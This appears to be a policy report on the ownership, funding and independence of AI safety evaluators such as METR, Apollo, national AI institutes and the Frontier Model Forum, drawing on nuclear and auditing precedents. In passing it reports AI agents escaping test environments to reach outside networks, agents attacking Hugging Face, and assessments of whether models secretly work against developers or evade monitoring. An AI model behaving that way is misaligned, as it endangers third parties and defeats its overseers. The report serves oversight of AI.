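Published documents leave other gaps. The pilot report named only its three leads, so seven of the study's 29 records for the network contain no documented role. Reports may also cover the leads' work more fully than everyone else's, and a role may be missing only because nobody wrote it down. Two of the three joint exercises also appear in the African sample, through Kenya, so the two halves of the study partly overlap. The researchers plan interviews to find out how the institutes agreed on their roles.

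Scoring errors may show whether unequal control damages the results. In the July exercise, automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers between 15% and 41% of the time, depending on the scoring model, and were generally least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India had no institute in the network, and Kenya had little control over the tools. But in February the scorer did worst in Japanese, disagreeing with human reviewers 18.9% of the time, even though Japan was one of that exercise's leads. A scorer's accuracy in a language may therefore depend more on the scoring model than on who ran the test.

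If a government's institute could not repeat a joint test alone, the government would have to trust the country that ran the models, much as outside evaluators have to trust a company that runs tests on its own machines.

### The case for a public owner

The 2023 British plan argued that governments could provide evaluations free from commercial pressure. This is an advantage over Accenture, whose sales depend partly on the success of the models it evaluates. But a government can have economic interests of its own. The Cabinet Office, which now owns the institute, also leads on AI strategy and the civil service's adoption of AI. According to its *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), the institute's vice-chair, Jade Leung, is also security adviser to a new AI Taskforce at the centre of government, which is meant to help the economy benefit from AI.

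The government invests in AI companies as well. Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* reports that the Cabinet Office shares control of a £500 million fund for British firms such as Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that grew out of Google DeepMind. An institute with no commercial stake can therefore have an owner that wants AI companies to succeed. None of this shows that anyone has softened a test, and Leung's two posts could even help by bringing safety warnings into discussions about growth.

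The need to protect secret information is a stronger reason for public ownership. A test of whether a model could help build a weapon may require knowledge that a government cannot safely give to a private company or nonprofit. But outsiders cannot check a test without seeing the questions. A second team with security clearance, preferably from an institute in another country or a part of government that does not promote AI, could repeat some of the work.

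Unlike any other owner, a government can change the law. It could require companies to hand over models for testing, or license private evaluators instead of doing all the work itself. So far both institutes have relied on voluntary agreements instead. British law would also have limited reach over an American company that chose not to sell its model in Britain, or whose own government had forbidden the transfer. The Anthropic episode shows what voluntary access can mean in practice. An institute also has a reason to be tactful about a company's current model if it fears losing access to the next one.

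Political direction could push the findings either way. Burnham has made control of AI the main goal of Britain's G20 presidency, so serious warnings would be useful to him. Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails. If the two institutes tested the same version of a model with the same access, a consistent gap between their conclusions could reveal pressure on one or both of them. Kyle said the British staff were scientists, "not politicians", but 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* also assigns them to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. In December 2025, the staff had been careful to avoid policy recommendations.

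Neither institute's mandate contains a firm duty to publish. The British plan provided for sharing findings where "appropriate", and the American statement of June 2025 included no commitment to publish test results. The Pentagon's test office, by contrast, has to produce a public version of its restricted reports. Burnham's office published the institute's letter the day after it was dated, while he was seeking international support for tighter control of AI. The mandate would not have required him to publish a letter that undermined his case.

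## What changes when no single AI company owns the evaluator?

An evaluator with one owner depends on that owner's priorities, whether the owner is a company or a prime minister. AI companies can own an evaluator jointly, so that each needs the others' agreement to change what the evaluator does. They can also give access to an outside organisation that works for several of them but belongs to none. Either way, each company keeps control of its own models, data and staff.

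### An industry body that doesn't inspect

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The members fund the Forum, and their representatives govern it. It publishes technical guidance and gives the companies a private channel for warning one another about threats. Its founders and several philanthropists also put more than $10 million into a fund for independent safety research.

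The Forum does not test its members' models, grade them or delay their releases. Its 2025 guidance treats outside assessment as a supplement to a company's internal work, for example to confirm a result or supply expertise the company lacks. The company still chooses the assessor and negotiates access.

Joint ownership makes it hard for one member to use the Forum against another, since the rest would object. It gives less protection against interests that all the members share. None of them wants slow or expensive assessments, and the Forum would probably never publish guidance that most of them strongly opposed. The research fund is also small for the size of the problem. By Brundage and colleagues' rough estimates, $10 million would pay for 17 to 33 audits at the lowest level of assurance they define.

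### How nuclear companies inspect one another

The American nuclear industry gave its joint body much more to do. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, the companies that ran the country's reactors had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Teams of INPO staff and experienced people on loan from other companies visit each plant roughly every two years. They spend about two weeks watching operators, reading records and talking to plant staff. The plant's owner receives a report and a grade from 1 (the best) to 5.

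In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees studied why companies took these reviews seriously. INPO announced the grades at a closed meeting of chief executives, so the head of a badly run company had to face colleagues who knew its grade. The companies' jointly owned insurer also considered the grades when it set premiums. And the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, could close a plant.

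At Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvanian plant, pressure from peers was not enough until the regulator closed the plant. In Rees's account, INPO criticised the plant's managers for years with little effect. The regulator shut the plant in March 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. With the plant closed and losing money, INPO told the company's directors that management had still not changed its approach, and the company's two top executives left in 1988.

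Rees's title refers to why the companies police one another. An accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. Suppose ten companies run reactors, and an accident would cost the company responsible 100 units and each of the others 30. A repair costs 2 units and lowers the chance of an accident by one percentage point. On average, it saves the plant's owner only 1 unit, so the owner has no financial reason to make it. But it saves the other nine companies a total of 2.7 units, so they have good reason to insist on it.

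The calculation changes if an accident sends customers to competitors. If each of the other nine companies would gain 5 units from a rival's accident, the same repair would cost them 0.45 units in expected business. AI companies compete for the same customers, whereas American electricity companies mostly had regional monopolies when they founded INPO and so had few customers to win from one another. AI companies do share some of the damage from an accident, since the Hugging Face attack led to calls for the whole field to slow down. But a company that looks safer than its rivals may gain from their embarrassment.

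INPO also keeps its reports from the public. An advocacy group tried to get copies from the regulator, and in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the regulator could withhold them. Confidentiality makes it easier for a plant's staff to admit mistakes, but outsiders have to take the system's quality largely on trust. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten most of the way through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, damage that neither INPO nor the regulator had caught.

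The Forum could copy INPO's visits fairly easily by lending engineers from one company to review another. But those engineers would be reading a direct competitor's plans. The Forum also has no insurer to act on a bad grade, and the United States has no regulator that can close an AI laboratory.

### METR leaves its parent

METR began as the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that mainly does theoretical research on AI safety. The team tested GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release in March 2023. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes the team's view that a reliable judgement would require testing the final version of the model and having ARC itself do the retraining. The team left ARC in December 2023 and became a separate charity with its own board.

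The separation gave METR control of its budget, hiring and continued existence, but could not give it a right to access anyone's models. METR described its early work with Anthropic, OpenAI and others as informal pilots, and said it wanted formal access arrangements but did not yet have them.

METR is funded by donations. In 2024 it won about $17 million through the Audacious Project, which brings large donors together to fund charities. METR's *Featured Research* states that METR takes no compensation for assessing risks, although companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access and tokens (units of model use that customers normally pay for). METR uses these for research and engineering as well as for evaluations. A company that withdrew them could therefore disrupt METR's daily work without reducing its income.

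### One report on four companies

In February and March 2026, METR tried to assess Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI at once. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether AI agents working inside these companies might deliberately cause harm, including what harm they could do, why they might try, and whether they would have the chance.

The process went as follows:

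1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and to non-public information about how it controlled its agents.
2. METR tested the models and wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public evidence METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote the public report, over which the companies, in METR's words, "had no editorial control". It came out in May.

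METR also says in the public report that the companies removed nothing else important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. Readers can therefore tell whether the missing material matters, but they have to trust METR's judgement of what was important.

The companies could not change METR's conclusions, but they could withhold the evidence for them. Suppose METR had found that one company's monitoring missed a third of its agents' forbidden actions. If the company refused to release the test data, METR might still be able to call the monitoring weak, but readers could not check that judgment, and the company could dispute it in public without showing the data.

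METR's report gives readers one evaluator's view of four companies, all assessed within the same month, though it doesn't provide the kind of second opinion that exposed the bias at Moody's. Assessing the companies together also puts some pressure on developers to take part, since one that stays out is easy to notice. But the companies weren't obliged to join, and any of them can decline next time.

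METR also reviews reports that companies write about themselves. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers part of an Anthropic risk report from February 2026, notes that Anthropic relied substantially on unpublished evidence. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with the company, and tried to mark where it had influenced the review's conclusions. Their long relationship had helped METR see more, but it also meant METR had more to lose if the relationship ended. METR did not judge whether Anthropic was right to leave the evidence out.

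A later METR study looked more closely at one company, Anthropic. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's finding that the company was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR had interviewed Anthropic's researchers and seen test scores for unreleased models. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with many of the conclusions but wrote, "We redacted a lot." He accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would help others speed up too. That reason is plausible, but a company could use it to withhold almost any evidence about why it is moving fast.

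### The argument over who decides what to publish

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". A few days later, OpenAI promised evaluators editorial independence. But Reuters reported that, as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic's position had changed by 8 October.

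Both companies disputed the description. Anthropic said that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, and that it wanted the right to approve reports only from new evaluators. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve the full text of reports, and that its practice was to remove confidential information and let evaluators disclose any major cuts.

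The two sides may have been using "editorial control" differently. Reuters had seen a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. A company can describe such a clause as ordinary protection for trade secrets, but the clause can also give it a veto over what the evaluator publishes, because the facts needed to judge a model's risk are often confidential. Even an evaluator that is otherwise free to write what it likes will struggle to explain why a safeguard fails if it can't say how the safeguard works.

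METR and Redwood's investigation at OpenAI shows how an evaluator can hold back without being ordered to. They planned to spend two days there but spent six, over three visits. They received the fuller set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. They changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments, and said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. They also said that the risk of deterring other companies from calling in outsiders after a serious incident influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

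That admission is unusually frank, and their concern is reasonable. If a harsh tone leads the next company to investigate itself in private, the public may learn less. But an evaluator that keeps softening its tone for this reason would gradually lose its independence from the companies it tests, even if none of them owned or paid it. METR and Redwood stood by their findings, and the published report still contained serious criticism, so the concern about tone probably affected emphasis more than substance. Readers can allow for that effect only because the investigators disclosed it.

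### What the embedded evaluators may do

Outside groups had tested early versions of OpenAI's models since GPT-4. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* explains that they usually applied their own methods to a particular capability. Embedded evaluation is meant to give them access to the training records, monitoring systems and people behind the model, as well as the model itself.

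Anthropic published its system on 15 October 2026. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* sets out three levels:

| Level | Access | Publication | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require limited redactions | None announced in October |
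| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second level | METR |

Evaluators at the second and third levels can publicly challenge a redaction, as long as they don't reveal the redacted material. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic may promote SecureBio afterwards. This gives Anthropic time to see whether a new partner can keep secrets. It also means that a new evaluator does its first work knowing that Anthropic will decide whether to promote it.

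OpenAI announced its own agreements with four organisations a month later. Apollo Research, which specialises in deceptive behaviour by AI models, is checking whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce is examining OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, is helping to monitor and debug training.

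The next table compares the terms known by late November for METR at Anthropic and for each of OpenAI's four assessors.

| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Office, company hardware and internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's risk assessors | Code, data and training results for agreed claims, models and periods | Model versions, test runs and monitoring records from one training run | Selected models, alignment tests, transcripts and safety documents | Model internals, studied with Goodfire's own tools |
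| Company approves evaluator's staff | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
| Interviews | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Approved employees; Apollo can suggest others | Unclear | Unclear | Works with OpenAI's researchers |
| Payment | None accepted | Unclear | None accepted | None, but OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace | Unclear |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Unclear | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Unclear |
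| Unreleased models | Probably, through internal systems | Access to selected ones | Access to versions saved during training | Access to at least one; no published results on internal-only models | Unclear |
| Walls between clients | METR staff on other Anthropic projects cannot see the work | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

Several of these terms are less generous than they look in a table. According to Clubic, Anthropic withholds customer data, legally protected communications and the design of its models, the last because evaluators may also work for competitors. Anthropic says it generally tries to share design details when a risk assessment needs them, but only after internal approval. Transluce will publish what further access it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which gives OpenAI at least some reason not to refuse.

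Six Apollo researchers will work at OpenAI for four months. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* relays a TechCrunch report that OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons, but has agreed not to do so merely because the material could make it look bad. That promise will be hard to enforce because a file can be both embarrassing and commercially valuable, and only OpenAI will know why it withheld the file.

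Goodfire's role differs enough from those of the other three outside assessors that "evaluator" may be the wrong word. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for Goodfire's findings, an arrangement thezvi compares to contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. If Goodfire had accepted, OpenAI would have owned one of its four outside assessors.

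Working inside two rival companies at once also creates a difficulty for METR. A shared evaluator is useful partly because it can compare developers, but the companies will let it in only if it keeps their secrets apart. The more strictly METR does this, the more it resembles two separate evaluators. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes yearly security audits and automatic escalation of any alert that stays unresolved for 12 hours. These measures address theft and carelessness, but they don't settle what happens if someone from METR working at Anthropic's offices learns of a flaw that probably exists at OpenAI too.

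### OpenAI's terms and Altman's promise

In September, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". When OpenAI published its plans in November, several safety researchers complained that the plans fell far short of that. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objected that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. She argued that interviews matter because employees "tell you what you're missing". None of the four assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's staff, the staff must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

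The rule on approaches is the most worrying of these limits. A scheduled interview helps when an evaluator already knows what to ask, but unscheduled approaches are how an outsider hears about things nobody wrote down. An employee who knows that OpenAI will hear about the contact may say nothing.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees or request a formal statement from OpenAI to confirm something they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Transluce expects a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, though it and OpenAI have not agreed on the details.

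OpenAI has a fair point about the lack of standards, and a company may reasonably start small. But Altman did not qualify his promise that way, and Anthropic gave METR roughly employee-level access a month before OpenAI published its terms. thezvi notes that OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government, and did not mention Altman's earlier promise. He welcomes the work and the choice of partners, but fears that OpenAI is retreating to the accord's weaker commitments.

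### Three dismissals and one chain of contact

OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang around the start of October, which bears on whether its staff will talk to evaluators. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) includes accounts from both sides. Balesni, who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, wrote that the company accused him in his exit call of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing its intellectual property and called the stated reason a pretext. Korbak said nobody had told him which of his messages to METR was the problem, or put anything in writing.

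Wang, by contrast, said that OpenAI had fired her for opening an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to the inbox for work and later could not get the IT department to revoke it.

OpenAI said all three had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and not only through contact with an outside evaluator. In a letter to OpenAI's safety leaders, the three asked the company to keep working with outsiders and to support open discussion between them and its researchers. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with these recommendations. METR, which may know what Korbak sent it, declined to comment. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, but their opinion is weak evidence about messages they have not seen.

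Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut ties with METR. It has not done so; METR was among the four groups OpenAI named in November. The effect on staff is harder to see. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, an engineer who doesn't know exactly what Korbak did wrong cannot tell which conversations are safe. A list of approved employees gives the people on it some protection, because nobody can reasonably punish them for a conversation the company arranged, but it gives everyone else much less.

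### Two clients, one contractor

AI companies that share an evaluator also share its mistakes. In 2026, models from Meta and Google reached outside companies during tests run by the same security contractor, Irregular, which tests what AI models can do in cyberattacks. These tests let the model attack practice targets, so somebody has to make sure it cannot reach real ones.

When a contractor runs a test, the contractor and the developer can easily each assume that the other has checked the barriers around it, so that nobody checks them. The contractor is usually best placed to do this, but the developer knows more about what its model can do, and so how strong the barriers need to be. The contract should name one person who confirms, before the test starts, that the model cannot leave the test environment, and someone at the developer who can stop the test.

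After a model escapes from a test, several parties need to know quickly, but the contractor running the test may not be free to tell them all. Suppose a contractor finds on Monday that Company A's model has escaped, and it is due to run the same test for Company B on Wednesday. Its contract with A forbids it to discuss A's results. It can cancel B's test, but B will want to know why, and B may already have run an earlier test with the same fault. The contractor can avoid this conflict only if a clause agreed in advance lets it warn other clients about flaws in its own systems. Any outside company whose network the model entered needs to know most urgently, since the intruder may still be there.

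Judging how Irregular, Meta and Google behaved would require a dated record of when each noticed the problem and whom it told. Two incidents with one contractor also do not prove that contractors are more dangerous than a company's own testers. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation that OpenAI was running itself.

### Evaluators and developers who know one another

No AI company owns METR, Apollo or Transluce, but these evaluators' staff often come from the same places as the companies' safety researchers. David Sacks and other critics say METR is not truly independent of Anthropic because both have roots in the AI safety movement.

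METR's history shows why they think so. Its founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. So did Paul Christiano, the OpenAI Foundation director who founded ARC, which METR's team was once part of. During that time, Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, recommended about $1.5 million in grants to ARC. Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's chief executives, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and later joined Anthropic.

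Evaluators are also connected through the standards they work with. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) records that METR staff contributed to AEF-1, a standard on the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluators. Transluce will use the same standard to describe its conditions at OpenAI. Experienced evaluators are the obvious people to write such a standard, but they may be slow to notice a conflict of interest they all share.

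The critics' objection could mean that METR will be lenient towards Anthropic because friends go easy on friends, which would make its reports too mild. It could also mean that METR will exaggerate dangers that Anthropic also talks about, because both believe AI could be catastrophic, which would make its reports too alarming. A critic who cites the same friendships as proof of both should say which error to look for.

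Defenders of these evaluators reply that hardly anyone else can do the work. A rule that excluded every former employee, grant recipient and friend would remove most of the people who know how a model might cheat on a test. INPO faced the same problem and borrowed reviewers from the companies under review. They could recognise a badly run control room because they had worked in control rooms. But INPO had two safeguards that two friends in a small field lack: it answered to the whole industry, and a regulator checked the same plants separately.

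Another reply is that connections should be judged by their results, and METR has published findings that its supposed friends might have preferred to avoid. Its report on the speed of Anthropic's development appeared while the company was preparing to go public and its chief executive was calling for the industry to slow down. This is evidence against simple loyalty, but it is weaker than it first seems, because investors may like to hear that a company is developing its products twice as fast as last year, and Anthropic's leaders agreed with much of the report.

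A finding that nobody in this circle wanted would be more convincing. For example, METR might conclude that a safety method its own researchers helped develop, and that Anthropic relies on, doesn't work on the newest models. Anthropic could not veto that conclusion under its current terms, but METR's staff would have to be willing to publish a negative finding about their own and their friends' work.

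## Which arrangements keep the function accountable to everyone it serves?

The failures described so far had different causes, so no single rule would have prevented them all. NASA's safety staff needed funding that the shuttle programme could not withhold. Scale AI's customers needed to know what would happen to their data if a rival bought into the company. The reviewers who advised against releasing Bard needed someone above their manager to see what they had originally written. Each protection also has a drawback, usually added time or expense and sometimes less frankness.

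### Functions inside one company

The head of a safety team can report to management on daily work and to a committee of the board on findings and disputes. If a product chief deletes a warning from a launch review, the committee still receives the original. This second reporting line protects information better than it protects the team. The director of the Pentagon's test office reports to Congress as well as to the Secretary of Defense, but the Secretary still cut most of the office's staff. Board members also need the time and knowledge to use what they receive. Product managers may say less to testers who report to the board.

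Internal audit gives the board another source of information. Banks and many other companies divide risk management into "three lines". The first line is the people who build and sell a product, who manage its risks day to day. The second line is risk specialists, who set rules and challenge the first line's judgement. The third line is internal auditors, who check whether the other two lines do what they claim. The auditors report to the board instead of to the managers whose work they check.

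Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, adapted this model in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023) and argued for the third line, internal audit, in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023). He argued that internal auditors could identify ineffective safety practices, give the board a more accurate picture of the risks and serve as a contact for whistleblowers.

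At the hypothetical Company A, the engineers test their own model, and the twelve testers then attack it and question the engineers' conclusions. Suppose two internal auditors later compare the test plan with the records and find that the testers dropped four of ten planned tests to meet the launch date. The report on the other six may be accurate, so rerunning those six would not have revealed the omission. The auditors have to be separate from the testers, or they would be checking their own work, as the safety manager at the Johnson Space Center did.

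Schuett bases his case on practice in other industries, where the three lines of defence have a mixed record. Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in 2013 that they had given banks a misplaced sense of security. A company can adopt the structure on paper and still give its risk specialists too little authority to challenge anyone. Internal audit costs little compared with training a model, but few people understand both auditing and frontier AI.

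A protected budget makes it harder for an owner to weaken a team by underfunding it instead of closing it. The budget has to cover computing power as well as salaries, because OpenAI's Superalignment team kept its leaders and its mandate while reportedly getting far less computing power than the company had promised. It should also specify amounts and dates, because a team can more easily check whether 50,000 chip-hours were available on the first day of the quarter than whether it received a fifth of the company's computing power. However, a budget fixed for two years may fund priorities that are out of date.

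A company could also require management to get the board's consent before dismissing the head of the function. Meta's Oversight Board, an outside body that reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, has a stronger version of this rule. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a trust holds the members' contracts, and its trustees must agree before anyone ends one. A rule like this can keep a poor manager in the job. It also protects only the people it names, so it would not have helped the three researchers OpenAI dismissed. A company could extend it by giving a hearing before the board committee to any tester dismissed within a year of reporting a severe flaw.

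The power to stop a release works best when appeals against it are recorded. The head of testing could hold a release for up to ten working days, and the chief executive could end the hold early only by sending written reasons to the board committee the same day. If Google had used such a rule, it would have had a record of who set aside the Bard reviewers' advice and why. Over several years, the records would also provide figures that outsiders now lack on how often testers ask for a delay and how often management refuses.

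The Columbia investigators preferred a stricter arrangement, in which an independent authority had sole power over safety waivers. Whenever testers can stop a release, an overcautious one can delay a useful product for little benefit. A time limit on the stop limits that delay, but a determined chief executive can wait for the stop to expire.

### Functions that serve several organisations

Clients that are separate companies have no common management to settle disputes, so they need to agree on more of the rules in advance.

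| Arrangement | Failure it addresses | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter that every client signs | The owner decides whatever the contracts leave open | Economic theory; Microsoft's reported test of GPT-4 in India | Slow to agree and to change |
| Equal service terms | The owner's tests come first | The worked example of reserved test days; no direct measurement | Idle testers in quiet months |
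| Data walls | Secrets reach the owner or a rival | Customers left Scale AI over this fear | The function learns less from comparing clients |
| Publication rights | A client buries a bad finding | METR's report on four companies | Some companies may refuse to take part |
| Cooling-off periods | Testers favour a past or future employer | Common in financial auditing; untested in AI | Fewer qualified people |
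| Clauses on a sale | A rival buys the evaluator and its files | Scale AI, Promptfoo and Hugging Face | The function is harder to sell |

Most of this evidence shows that a problem exists, or that people fear it, but is little help in judging how well the remedy works. Publication rights are the exception, because METR published conclusions that four companies could not edit.

Equal service terms should cover more than the number of test days. If clients A and B each get 100 days, but A can book its days in launch week while B has to wait a month, B gets worse service. The charter should therefore set the same maximum wait and the same scoring rules for everyone, along with a rule for who goes first when two launches coincide. Each client can then check its own waiting times and repair rates for gradual changes.

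No charter can list every document a tester might need. Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators write a plan before testing starts that states the question, the version of the system, the methods and the evidence they need. Evaluators would record any later change and the reason for it. A company that objects to a request would have to suggest an alternative, and if the two sides still disagreed, an arbitrator would make a binding decision. The evaluator could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a company could not get a pass by withholding information.

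Brundage and colleagues go further and want auditors to draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without a good reason. Suppose B will not hand over the logs from its monitoring system. Under the first approach, the report would state that nobody could assess the monitoring. Under the second, the evaluator would assume that the monitoring has a serious weakness, which would give B more reason to cooperate. But someone has to judge whether B's reason for refusing is good. Logs full of customers' medical records, for example, might justify a refusal, or at least a delay while B removes the names.

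One of the main reasons to share an evaluator is that a flaw found at one company may exist at another, and data walls conflict with this. Kalkar and colleagues suggest releasing combined, anonymous findings about recurring faults. This would work well with fifty clients but poorly with three, because if the function announced that one client had a faulty monitor, each of the other two would know that the fault lay with one of two companies. A safer rule would have the function turn the flaw into a new test and run it on every client without saying what prompted it.

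A sale clause has to take effect before the new owner takes control. It could require 90 days' notice, stop the function from opening new client files during that period, and let clients leave without penalty and have their data deleted. The law may not provide this protection. A 2025 version of AB 1405, a California bill on AI auditors, would have let an auditor share clients' information with a prospective buyer of its practice if both signed a nondisclosure agreement, according to a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis. That is reasonable when one accounting firm buys another, but it would be alarming if the buyer were a client's main competitor, because its staff would still know what they had read after signing the agreement.

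### How pooled funding would work

An evaluator might get $3 million of its $5 million yearly income from one company. If the company dislikes a report and does not renew the contract, the evaluator loses 60% of its income and probably many of its staff.

Suppose instead that five companies pay equal amounts into a voluntary fund, which supplies all of the evaluator's income. If the same company leaves, the fund shrinks by 20%. If the fund spreads the cut evenly, the evaluator loses about $1 million and the other evaluators lose the same share of their funding, so leaving is a poor way to punish one evaluator. If the payment is a levy required by law, the company cannot withdraw it and the evaluator loses nothing.

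There are two detailed proposals for such a fund. Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie set out a voluntary one in Tech Policy Press in July 2025, and Kalkar and colleagues proposed a compulsory one in 2026. The compulsory fund would work like this:

1. **Who pays.** A law makes frontier developers pay in advance. Companies that build AI into their own products join later.
2. **On what basis.** Each company pays a fee based on the expected work, including how many families of models it has, how much they change and how complex they are to assess. Smaller companies pay less.
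3. **Who holds the money.** A fund administrator collects the fees and divides them among evaluations, a protected reserve, new methods and evaluators, public reporting and running costs.
4. **Who assigns the evaluator.** Qualified evaluators submit test plans with prices. A committee appointed for fixed terms first judges their competence and security, and only then compares costs. The company can object that an evaluator has a conflict or lacks a skill, but it cannot choose its own.
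5. **What earns payment.** The administrator pays when the evaluator completes agreed stages, such as delivering the evidence. The evaluator earns no more for a favourable result or for finding more faults.
6. **Who re-checks.** A separate oversight body reviews some evaluations at random, along with the most important ones and any that attract credible complaints. If a company disputes a finding, the reserve pays for a second team that took no part in the original work.

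Koivula and Tlaie would instead have each company pay 0.05% of its capital expenditure on general-purpose AI into a fund, which comes to $9.5 million for a company that spends $19 billion and $50 million for one that spends $100 billion. Charities could also contribute. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, select and pay the assessors, and move them to a different company after a set period.

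Under the workload fee, a company can save money by describing a major change to its model as a minor one. The spending formula avoids this, but a small developer with an unusually dangerous model would pay very little. The formula would also raise plenty of money. Koivula and Tlaie put each contribution in the same range as the average audit fees of the large American companies in the S&P 500. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised nonprofits and government institutes have only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI, so a fund of this size would probably run short of evaluators before it ran short of money.

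### Who controls the pool

Pooling payments in a fund makes the evaluator dependent on the fund's administrator instead of its largest customer. An evaluator that gets all its income from the fund could lose 100% of it by displeasing the administrator, compared with 60% in the original example. The fund is therefore an improvement only if the administrator has less of a stake in the results than the companies do.

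Kalkar and colleagues would keep companies and evaluators out of the fund's governance. A publicly accountable body would approve its budget and fees, and outside auditors would check its accounts every year. But they also place the administrator within the oversight body that decides which evaluators qualify and reviews their work, although they want the two to be governed separately. If that separation failed, the same few people could approve evaluators, assign them work and judge its quality.

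The voluntary fund has a more obvious weakness, because the companies under test would have a large say in how it starts. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum bring the founding companies together and provide the first money. A levy set by law would fix this, though lawmakers could later cut it.

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit that would set standards, inspect audits and withdraw an auditor's accreditation. To stop one government from controlling it, they would let several governments appoint and remove members of its board. They also want many of those members to come from outside the AI and auditing industries. The same rules could apply to a fund, but governments that disagree about AI might struggle to agree on who should run it.

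Existing institutions have tried parts of the pooled model.

| Institution | Who pays | Who picks the reviewer | Limit as a precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, US | Listed companies and brokers, by law | Companies still hire their own auditors | The levy pays for inspecting auditors, not for audits |
| Food and Drug Administration, US | Drug companies, through fees | The agency reviews the trial results itself | The reviewer is also the regulator |
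| Financial Conduct Authority, UK | The firm under review | The regulator or the firm | Covers single reviews that the regulator orders |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta, through a trust | Not applicable | Needs more money from Meta to continue |
| Health Effects Institute, US | The government and vehicle makers | Independent committees | Researches air pollution and does not certify products |

Meta's Oversight Board shows that a trust can protect a body's independence without a law, but only for a limited time. Meta initially gave the trust $130 million, meant to last six years, and could not take it back, so it could not punish the board for an unwelcome decision in year two by withdrawing the money. But as the six years ran out, the board had more reason to worry about what Meta would do next.

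None of these institutions combines a levy, assignment by an independent party and routine re-checks. The Gujarat experiment came closest to combining them, but its researchers could not tell which part had made the auditors more honest. Brundage and colleagues therefore call for urgent research into payment models without recommending one. Some advocates have a stake in the outcome. Uma Kalkar and Rumman Chowdhury, for example, work at Humane Intelligence, a company that evaluates AI systems and could receive work from a compulsory fund.

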